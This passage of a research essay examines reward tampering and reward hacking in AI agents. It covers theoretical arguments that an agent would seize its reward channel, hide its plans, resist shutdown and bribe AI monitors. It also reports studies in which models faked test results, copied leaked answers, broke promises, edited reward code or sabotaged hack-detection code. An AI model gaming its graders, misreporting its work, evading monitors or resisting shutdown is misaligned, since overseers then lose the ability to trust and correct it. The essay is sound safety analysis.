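Cohen later noticed that the paper should have stated separately that a test must be possible. If the agent knows it has stopped receiving rewards but still tries to maximise the rewards it would have received, nothing it sees from then on can separate the two hypotheses. A rational agent would then maximise an average of the rewards under each hypothesis, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. According to Cohen's essay, a very capable agent would place a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources to protecting it, but would also devote vast resources to making the world better, in case the box was what counted. Cohen considers designs of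 this kind potentially promising. If that is right, much of the danger comes from the agent's ability to find out which hypothesis is true, since an agent that stayed unsure would have a reason to keep doing the task.

### Defending a captured channel

An agent with a long horizon would gain little from covering the camera for one afternoon. Its operators would notice, take the paper away and perhaps switch the agent off, and it would lose the reward it could have earned later. The plan with the highest expected reward is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible and prevent anything from disturbing it. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the possible disturbances.

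To show how far this could go, Cohen describes an agent that is already almost certain of full reward for the next million years. If it can cut the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million, it will. Assuming that the agent would lose all million years of reward if it failed, the improvement adds about 0.9 years of full reward in expectation. Using energy doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so even a much smaller gain would justify using more. According to The Conversation, people would end up competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the same result as leaving no energy for things like growing food.

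By the same reasoning, the agent would resist being shut down. It can't be certain of its future reward while people can switch it off, so it would hide its plan until they could no longer stop it. Cohen considers several ways to prevent this and finds them all inadequate.

Developers could build an agent whose predictions all assume that nobody will press the off switch, which would leave it no reason to guard the switch. But a plan to protect the camera works better if it doesn't depend on the agent staying on. The agent might, for example, start a second agent to protect the camera, and the switch wouldn't stop that one.

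Having other AI systems watch the agent wouldn't necessarily help. If those systems also maximise long-term reward, the agent can offer them full reward forever in exchange for looking away, and they would have no reason to refuse. This objection applies only to overseers that maximise long-term reward, and one that had learned by imitating careful people wouldn't obviously take the offer.

A third idea is to look inside the agent for signs that it plans to tamper with its reward. Suppose the developers never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent predicts a reward of 1, it expects to take control of the reward channel, and the developers can switch the agent off. Cohen agrees that a perfect detector would be valuable for deciding when to do this. But if developers instead train the agent to avoid setting off the detector, it has reason to tamper and take only as much reward as the detector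 allows.

An agent that believes the box hypothesis might also seek power, to make sure that the world goes well and the number stays high, but a takeover that made the world worse would lower its reward. A takeover could also lower the reward of an agent that believes its reward depends on how satisfied a particular person is, because that person might well not be satisfied afterward. For an agent that believes the camera hypothesis, what happens to people affects its reward only if they can affect the camera.

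*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites Cohen and colleagues for a shorter claim, that self-preservation combined with reward tampering is the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if it is feasible. Cohen co-authored both papers, so the citation isn't independent confirmation. The shorter claim is easier to defend. A secured reward channel gives the maximum reward at every step, and the agent or something acting for it has to survive to keep the reward coming. The 2022 argument also explains how an agent that doesn't yet know where its reward comes from would discover this strategy. Both claims depend heavily on whether lasting control is feasible, and neither paper can show that it is for a real system.

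*Superintelligent Agents* discusses tampering right after *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. A standard example is a game character that learned to run right because the star was always at the right-hand edge of the screen. Cohen told Hear This Idea that more advanced agents should make fewer such mistakes, because they would consider both explanations and check which was right. The agent with the camera, however, is already right about what delivers its reward, so on this view better learning would fix goal misgeneralisation but lead to tampering.

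### Short episodes that end on schedule

The case for endless defence depends on rewards far in the future, which most current training leaves out. If only the next hour's rewards count, cutting the risk to the camera from one in a million to one in ten million gains the agent about three thousandths of a second of full reward, so it would gain more by doing nearly anything else. A discount factor has a similar effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, full reward forever is worth only 100 steps of reward, and the same cut in risk adds less than a ten-thousandth of one step. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent with a one-hour horizon would try to take over the world, but he is nervous about developers seeing how much longer they can safely make the horizon.

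Short episodes also give an agent less reason to run the test. In the calculation above, an agent that gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance needs more than 150 further steps for the test to be worthwhile, but the bug-fixing job lasts 40. The bug-fixing model also can't run the paper test and act on the result within an episode, because its only reward comes after the last turn.

However, the agent may learn the answer without running a test. Cohen separates the period whose rewards an agent cares about from the period it can learn from. An agent that cares only about reward in the present episode can still use everything that happened in earlier ones as evidence. If a fault in the grading script once gave full marks to a broken program, that episode is evidence against the hypothesis that reward depends on whether the program works, even though no agent planned it. Such faults seem quite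 likely over many thousands of training episodes.

An agent that has learned this way still has reason to tamper whenever it has enough time left, and putting a piece of paper in front of a camera takes seconds. Short episodes therefore weaken the argument that the agent will permanently defend the channel much more than they weaken the argument that it will tamper. *Superintelligent Agents* makes a similar but more limited claim, that short planning horizons reduce an AI's ability to come up with complex and dangerous plans.

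The agent also has to be unable to change the schedule. If training adds up rewards until a timer signals that an hour has passed, an agent that breaks the timer can keep collecting reward. Cohen advises asking how long the agent would need to break the timer, which could be much less time than it would need to take over the world. A developer can partly avoid the problem by adding up a fixed number of rewards instead. The agent then gains nothing by prolonging the episode unless it can also change the count.

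Cohen's own design for this purpose, Boxed Myopic AI, seals the human operator in a room with the agent for the whole episode. The agent can only display text, and the operator reads it and gives rewards. The episode ends before the operator leaves, and tripwires end it early if anything threatens the seal, so nothing that happens after the door opens can earn the agent reward. The agent might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen calls that bad but not a disaster, because the damage would be limited to the operator's brain. It may spread further, since operators are supposed to pass on what they have learned once they leave. Even so, the agent has no reason to aim for any particular effect outside. Cohen concedes that the set-up would be "a bit of an ordeal" and that few developers would choose it unless regulation required physical containment or they were trying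 to prevent this specific problem.

### Objections to the assumptions

The assumption about built-in bias is false for some agents, as Cohen accepts. A program that has only ever seen chess positions can explain its rewards as coming from winning. The rival explanation has to include a planet, a computer that simulates the games and a memory cell that records who won. A learner that prefers simple explanations would give this one almost no weight. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. That would raise the break-even point in the calculation above to about 1.5 million steps, and the rival explanation for the chess program would take far more than 20 extra bits.

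Cohen replies that most economically valuable work happens in the real world. An agent doing this work already needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and the people who run them. With that model, it needs very little more to describe the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees. Developers sometimes turn a real problem into a small artificial one, as with protein folding. But an AI advanced enough to be dangerous could do that for itself, so developers would have less reason to confine it to toy worlds.

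This argument is persuasive for an agent with a command line and knowledge of how software works. Cohen also argues that a learner which dismissed the camera hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable ideas and become less competent in general. That argument seems weaker, because developers might be able to bias the learner against this one hypothesis without affecting how it treats others.

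The hosts of Hear This Idea suggested that during training, the developers could occasionally hold a piece of paper in front of the camera and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that a slightly altered hypothesis would still fit the data, namely that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is a little more complicated than the original, and Cohen was open to the idea that enough changes of this kind could make it too complicated for the agent to consider. He said he would be interested in people working out whether that is feasible.

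Other critics doubt that the agent could run its test without giving up much reward. Cohen replies that this amounts to claiming that no such test exists among all the actions open to a very capable agent, and that the claim needs an argument for each particular setting. That is a reasonable burden of proof if the agent can act freely in the world. But Cohen's own account of shutdown implies that some tests put more reward at risk than they appear to. If operators switch off an agent they catch tampering, then an agent they catch holding paper in front of its camera loses all its future reward, and a longer horizon makes that loss larger. To avoid the loss, the agent would need a test that looked innocent or went unnoticed, or it could wait for an accident to distinguish the two hypotheses.

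Cohen's essay quantifies these doubts with estimates that deliberately favour the optimists. The estimates cover very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem. Cohen gives a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35% of such agents, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. The chance that every one of them violates at least one of the six assumptions is 10%. After adding other routes to survival, such as well-enforced laws, Cohen puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. These figures are personal judgements, most useful for showing how little Cohen expects luck to help, since one dangerous agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

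Another objection is that the agent will learn where its reward comes from, but this won't change what it wants. A monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would turn him towards a goal he doesn't share. Similarly, an agent might learn that the camera determines its reward and adjust its plans, but still care about the world.

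Cohen replied that the argument doesn't depend on the agent's deeper motives. If the agent uses reward to work out what counts as success and then pursues success, it will behave as the argument predicts. Cohen compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably go to jail if he tried to enter the White House, a prediction we can make without knowing his reason for trying.

The reply works for an agent that takes reward as evidence about its goal, as Cohen and colleagues define theirs. It doesn't answer the case of the monk, who never treated pleasure as evidence of what to value. Whether trained networks resemble the monk is a separate question. Even an agent that resembled the monk might have reason to control the feedback channel, because further training could change its goal.

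## Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument treats reward as evidence about its goal, while the monk who turns down the drug does not. Developers of language models choose a score and an update rule, but they don't choose between these two designs. The network ends up with whatever motives the updates happen to produce.

### What a policy-gradient update reinforces

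Suppose the bug-fixing model makes ten attempts at the same bug, and two of them score 1 while the rest score 0. In one of the two, it found and fixed the bug. In the other, it wrote in its reasoning that the grading script reads only the last line of the log, and then printed a fake pass there. The average score is 0.2, so the honest fix and the fake pass both get a weight of +0.8, and each of the eight failures gets −0.2.

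The update applies to the model's reasoning as well as its commands. Afterwards, the model is slightly more likely to fix bugs properly, print fake passes, and comment on the grading script.

Which of these tendencies grows in the long run depends on averages. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader, and let $q_G$ and $q_T$ be the pass rates with and without such reasoning. If a single number in the network sets the log-odds of $p$, the average update to that number is proportional to

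$$p\,(1-p)\,(q_G - q_T)$$

The formula includes pass rates but not the model's motives. If the model passes 50% of the time when it thinks about the grader and 30% of the time when it doesn't, training makes it think about the grader more often, whether doing so led to fake passes or just to more careful work. If the two pass rates are equal, training on average doesn't change how often the model thinks about the grader.

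When $p$ is zero, the whole expression is zero, so training never reinforces tampering that the model never tries. When $p$ is small, growth is slow at first. In this simple set-up, tampering that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common, but it can then displace honest work.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) write that many current models probably finish training without learning certain hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. A model might also try a crude hack early on, get caught and penalised, and so never discover a subtler version that would have worked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives some evidence that a model's starting point matters. Fine-tuning models on examples of exploits mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already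 find when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS models used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen models in under 5%.

Long horizons leave room for tampering that takes many steps, but a model has to stumble on such tampering before training can reinforce it. Suppose a hack needs six commands in a row, and a model that isn't aiming at anything has a 10% chance of issuing each one at the right moment. It will complete the hack about once in a million attempts. A model that thinks of the whole plan once in a thousand attempts, and then carries out each step correctly 95% of the time, will complete it about once in 1,400. The same training algorithm would therefore have far more successful tampering to reinforce in the second model.

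### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls such an agent a "reward optimizer" and defines it strictly, as one that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the network is presumably processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen ways of noticing trash, grabbing it and dropping it in. Later the robot becomes clever enough to learn that the button causes the updates. It could then seize the button and press it, but a robot that cares about putting trash in the can has no reason to, because this would train it to press buttons and less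 trash would end up in the can.

Turner argues that training an agent for high reward need not produce one that wants high reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always comes with reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced people who mostly want other things.

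Some learning algorithms also provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. According to Turner, these proofs don't apply to realistic agents, because they assume the agent explores everything. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the proofs did apply to realistic agents, a person's brain could force them to cross the world for cocaine because it would be extremely rewarding.

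These points show that reward isn't the agent's goal by definition, but they don't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. The example of the red object works because reward, the goal and redness always go together. A flawed grader sometimes gives more reward for behavior that doesn't accomplish the task, and in those cases an agent that pursues reward scores higher than one that pursues the task. Mallen and Shlegeris make this point about the motives developers intend, arguing that training pushes against the motive to obey if disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward.

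Even if Turner is right about motives, the robot may still try to take the button. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the robot would probably want control of it to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking and not reward-seeking, but either motive could lead the robot to take the button from the person who holds it.

Turner has also criticised Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's paper for assuming that trained policies will maximise reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. This seems unfair, since the paper spells out its assumptions about how the agent reasons. But the criticism is a reasonable warning against applying the paper to every network trained with rewards.

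### Buttons that set the reward

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradients. A *model-free* agent learns which actions to take without learning to predict their results, while a *model-based* agent learns to predict those results and uses the predictions to plan.

A commenter on the essay proposed a thought experiment that separates the two. An agent in a grid world has a simple task close to where it starts. An automated system far away then sets a row of buttons, whose pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the system picks a pattern that matches how well the agent did its task, and in the other 1% it picks at random. An agent that learned to set the buttons itself could gain roughly 1% more reward.

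The commenter expected a model-free agent to learn the task and never learn to use the buttons if pressing them at random usually led to a very bad reward. If random pressing did little harm, a fair share of such agents would start pressing the buttons instead of doing the task, and would slowly learn the good patterns. The commenter also expected many model-based agents to learn to use the buttons even if mistakes led to very bad rewards. Agents built to explore and solve hard problems would do so most reliably.

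Turner replied that these were somewhat like the predictions Turner would make, but that the essay made a narrower point. If the buttons are out of easy reach and the agent doesn't come across them early, it won't want to press them by the time it understands them. The commenter answered that the exploring agent would still go for the buttons once it had worked out how. Turner hadn't studied that design but didn't expect it to optimise reward in the cases the essay covers. These are expectations, not experimental results, but they show how much the disagreement depends on the type of agent.

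Language models have features of both model-free and model-based agents. Developers train them mostly with policy gradients, which are model-free. But even before any reinforcement learning, a language model can write out a plan, predict what each command will do and pick the best one.

### A model that already knows what a grader is

The trash robot learns about the button only after it has come to care about trash, but a language model learns about graders during pretraining, from textbooks on reinforcement learning, stories about machines that want reward, and many unit tests. When reinforcement learning begins, the model can already write that the hidden tests probably check for an empty list, and if that thought helps it earn reward, the update reinforces it.

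In 2022 Turner noted that the essay hadn't analysed pretrained models. Since language models already have the concept of reward from pretraining, Turner has withdrawn the argument that agents start thinking about reward too late in training for it to become a main motive. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

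*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when reasoning about reward would become dominant. It sorts attempts by whether the agent reasons about reward, and lets the agent improve at both kinds. On a single task, reward-seeking can win because it gets more reward from the start or because it improves faster. With many tasks, it also matters how well learning carries over between them. A trick for fixing date formats doesn't help with a chess puzzle, but the habit of asking what the grader will check helps with both. In simulations where reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the alternative, more varied training made it more likely to dominate, even if it was very rare at first.

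The conclusion depends heavily on those two conditions. Arithmetic also carries over between tasks, as one commenter pointed out, and so do the general reasoning skills that developers want. The model also assumes that learning to do a task honestly doesn't help with attempts that involve thinking about reward, an assumption its author calls probably quite unrealistic. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a large training run. The toy model is mainly useful for explaining how long and varied training could favour reward-seeking even if every individual task could be learned without it.

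### Whether gaming on easy tasks spreads

If what a model learns from one flawed grader carries over to others, developers can't judge the danger of tampering by looking only at tasks where tampering is possible. Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether it does in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. They trained an assistant on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, where it could see and edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

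By Turner's count, the assistant changed the reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model that hadn't gone through the series of tasks never did so in 100,000 trials. Retraining the assistant not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

Turner takes the low rate as support for the 2022 essay, since the assistant nearly always left an obviously exposed reward function alone. That is a fair reading of the assistant's goals, but reinforcement learning needs only a few successes to strengthen a behavior. At the same rate, a training run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 24 cases of tampering, and each would earn a high reward. Training on easy forms of gaming can supply the first attempts at tampering without producing an agent that pursues reward.

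MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took a pretrained model, taught it about certain hacks through made-up documents or instructions in the prompt, and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. One of the hacks made the test program quit early with a code that signals success.

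The model learned to hack, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to have better goals than it had. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chats, but it still behaved badly as an agent.

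Three changes to training reduced the spread: preventing the model from hacking, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, which is called *inoculation prompting*. With the most effective prompts, the model still hacked in over 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

This last result is difficult to explain if training teaches only "do whatever scores well". The hacks and the rewards were much the same with and without the permission, but hacking was cheating without it and following instructions with it. An update strengthens an action together with whatever in the network made it likely, and the prompt seems to have changed what made the hack likely.

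Work on other models has given mixed results. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both models learned to hack, kept hacking in tasks with a different structure, and sought reward more often than before training. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Neither developed the extreme misbehaviour that Anthropic's researchers saw. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which repeats the Anthropic study with openly available models and tools, does report some of this misbehaviour. It was more common in runs where the model reasoned openly about the hack than in runs where it hacked while writing as though it were solving the problem.

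Hacking itself therefore spreads fairly reliably from task to task, but the rest depends on the model and how developers train it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested ways to prevent hacking in a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could overwrite the tests that graded it. It compared penalties for attempts flagged as hacks, negative rewards for them, and inoculation prompting. The best versions performed about as well as a model trained without the loophole.

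### Three motives that can earn the same reward

A model can score highly in training for at least three reasons. The bug-fixing model might have learned to pursue the grader's approval, or it might have learned to pursue working code. It might also have learned habits that happened to correlate with high scores, without pursuing any goal.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* gives a plausible example of such a habit. In many training tasks there is no user to report back to, so a model that stops to say it is stuck earns no reward, while one that keeps going still might. The model may therefore learn never to stop. As it becomes more capable, it finds smaller and smaller flaws in the grader, and persistence alone can lead it to exploit them.

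Developers can tell these motives apart only in situations where they lead to different actions:

| Situation | Seeks reward | Seeks task success | Has habits that went with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test rejects correct code | Satisfies the test | Keeps the correct code and reports the fault | Does whatever used to work when a test failed |
| The model learns that the tests no longer affect its score | Stops caring about the tests | Still fixes the bug | Still tries to make the tests pass |
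| Developers credibly offer a high reward for useless work | Does the useless work | Would rather fix the bug | Probably carries on as usual |
| Nobody is scoring the work | Hard to predict; may act as if someone were | Fixes the bug | Acts as it did on similar tasks in training |

Mallen and Shlegeris call offers like the one in the third row "honest tests". A reward-seeker would take the reward, even if it knew developers would then try to train the tendency away. But a model that cared about keeping its influence after release would turn the offer down to avoid exposure. So would a *schemer*, which wants power for some long-term goal and earns reward only as a means to it. In this test, both look just like a model that wants working code.

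Their broader theory, the *behavioural selection model*, is that a motive gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Reward-seekers, schemers and the right mixture of narrow habits all do well by this standard. But when a model with narrow habits meets a new kind of task that none of them covers, a general motive such as reward-seeking can score higher, and training then strengthens that motive. A few narrow habits may still be enough if developers use only a few reward functions, and such habits take less reasoning, which can make them faster and more reliable. The theory can't predict which motive training will favour most, and a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the theory leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

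### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The second row of the table suggests an experiment in which researchers change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, together with OpenAI, and reported it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

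Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable because some models recognised the set-up as a test and sided with the user, expecting a grader to reward that. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards, for example, double quotation marks in code, and company leaders who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use double quotation marks measures how far the model follows the grader.

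The opposing preference is included because a model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please, though the signal was weaker for the user-pleasing version.

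They then applied it to checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run in the line of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader rose as reinforcement learning went on. How it chose between users, company leaders and an invented EU law changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to whatever the documents described.

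A higher-stakes test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it couldn't finish without that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate. Its honesty after seeing the documents about the honesty-rewarding grader therefore seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

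Models that have learned to hack show the same sensitivity. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained a version of GPT-OSS 120b to hack. That version favoured the grader by 86 percentage points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the original. A shorter account, also called *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, reports a smaller rise for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so a narrow habit is a less likely explanation.

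This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model more reward-seeking. It comes from a limited set of tasks and one lineage of models without safety training. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose.

It also falls short of Turner's definition. For a prediction about future systems, Turner requires a model that picks reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The model that broke its promise did finish the task, so it put the grader ahead of honesty but not ahead of the task. In a case closer to Turner's definition, a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, and a block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones. The model answered 4. But the researchers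 chose that example by hand, and the model had no way to set its own score.

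## Evidence from current models that interfere with their graders

In several 2026 studies, models could reach part of the grading, unlike the late o3 checkpoint, and many of them exploited that access. Capability, horizon and the kind of training could each explain how often they did so, but the three are hard to separate because companies tend to give their most capable models the most reinforcement learning and the longest tasks.

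### Thirteen models with shortcuts in reach

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of task: processing data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Each task has six steps. The model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task, and its instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. Hidden tests check whether the answer is right. A separate rule-based check searches the full log of the model's actions for signs of an exploit, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

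In one task, o3 had to pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. In one run, it looked around the folder, found a file meant for the grader that listed the answers, and copied them in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that checks submissions, found that the script never opens the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

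Both runs gamed the grading without altering it. Across all models, tampering, such as editing the code that measures a program's speed, made up 19% of exploits. Skipping or faking a required step made up 31%, and using leaked answers made up 24%, so the benchmark's overall rates mostly reflect gaming.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
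| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Capability, at least as measured by the share of tasks solved, doesn't explain the differences in exploit rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solve about the same share, but on standard tasks Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits and o3 had a rate of 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploit rate is only about 0.26, and part of that may come from exploits that produced right answers. However, the models all solve between 76% and 89% of the tasks, so these results are weak evidence about what happens over a wider range of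 ability.

### What the DeepSeek comparison isolates

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. V3 was then trained mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the grading in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was between 11 and 16 percentage points higher for each of the four kinds of work.

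Thaman seems right to treat this as strong evidence about the whole training process but not as a clean test of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also lacked the supervised examples, which may have taught V3 what people expect from an assistant. A model without those examples might take more shortcuts even if reinforcement learning had taught it nothing about graders. A cleaner comparison would be to test V3 before and after a long stretch of additional reinforcement learning.

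Some of the smallest reported rates also seem too small for the sample. Each model did ten instances of each kind of work, so a single exploit should be more than 1% of the steps in that category, but V3's rates for the four categories are all between 0.4% and 0.8%. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is too large for this to change the conclusion, but differences of a few tenths of a percent between other models probably mean nothing.

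The same pattern appears at the other companies. OpenAI's exploit rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, and Google's from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At Anthropic, the rate is 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman classes 3.7 Sonnet as more reliant on reinforcement learning for reasoning, but could directly verify training details only for the DeepSeek pair. Sonnet 4.5 is also the newer and more successful model, and its training included reinforcement learning too. The Anthropic pair is therefore better evidence that other parts of training can bring the exploit rate back down as models improve.

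### Longer chains and harder tasks

To study horizon, Thaman linked up to seven tasks into a chain, each needing files from the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately at three and four, and jumped to an average of 8.1% at five. They levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains. The increase was steeper for models trained mainly with reinforcement learning.

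The length of a chain is the length of the task, not the optimisation horizon, so this result supports Cohen's worry less than it appears to. The models were not trained on these chains. Each model's optimisation horizon, meaning the number of later rewards that counted in its training, was therefore the same whether it faced a chain of two tasks or seven.

A longer chain also gives a model more opportunities to take a shortcut, so the rate per chain would rise even if the model behaved the same way on every task. If it had a 1.7% chance of taking a shortcut on each task, about 3% of two-task chains and 8% of five-task chains would contain at least one. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would produce a smooth climb to about 11% at seven tasks, with no jump or plateau.

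Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, which is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm that its work is right. If that explanation is correct, the fifth task should produce more exploits even when a model does it outside a chain. The benchmark also scores single tasks separately, which could settle this. The jump also rests on very few cases. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, which makes 65 five-task chains across the 13 models, and 8.1% of 65 is about five.

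There is firmer evidence that models use exploits more often on harder tasks. Each task has a hard version with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. An honest solution took a median of 23 commands on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard versions, including the two Claude models that had no exploits on the standard tasks. The increases for those two models are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant.

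Because each model is compared with itself, differences in capability and training can't explain the increase. The result fits the break-even calculation and the idea that long jobs lead to interference mainly because they are hard. But the hard versions also contain more decoy files. Thaman says the available shortcuts stay the same, yet elsewhere lists decoys among the material that a secure environment should keep away from the model, so the extra decoys may account for some of the increase.

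### Closing off the shortcuts

Thaman then separately tested four ways to make the environment harder to exploit. Protecting the grading files and rejecting badly formed answers reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%. Hiding files that the task didn't need reduced it to 4.1%, checking each step to 4.4%, and randomising intermediate outputs to 5.2%. Using all four together reduced it to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

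The models and their training were the same in both conditions, so most of the exploits depended on what the models could access. The models could evidently also do most of the work honestly. Without the file of leaked answers, o3 solved the log task the intended way.

The 0.8% includes only exploits that the rules recognise. Thaman expects such measures to help less as models find subtler exploits, unless developers keep improving the grading. The tasks lasted at most 15 minutes, which left the models little time to look for a way around a new barrier.

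### Training on a flawed reward in small worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained their own models, so they could measure behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, into text for language models. Some of these worlds have both an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

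In Boat Race, for example, the model is supposed to drive laps around a track, but it earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4.

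These first results are hard to interpret because the prompts didn't tell the models what the task was. A low hidden score can mean that a model exploited the reward or that it misunderstood the world. A high score can also be an accident. In a world about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a good safety score because it mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect and walked into it.

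Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum. After training, every model had a gap between observed and hidden reward, and none had shown a comparable gap before. In Boat Race, the two largest trained models each earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

In another world, Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden in two of its three runs, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model scored higher on both measures, but the gap between observed and hidden scores was about 15 points for both models. Çağatan and Zhao ran out of budget before the largest model's training had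 settled in either of these worlds, so its figures are provisional.

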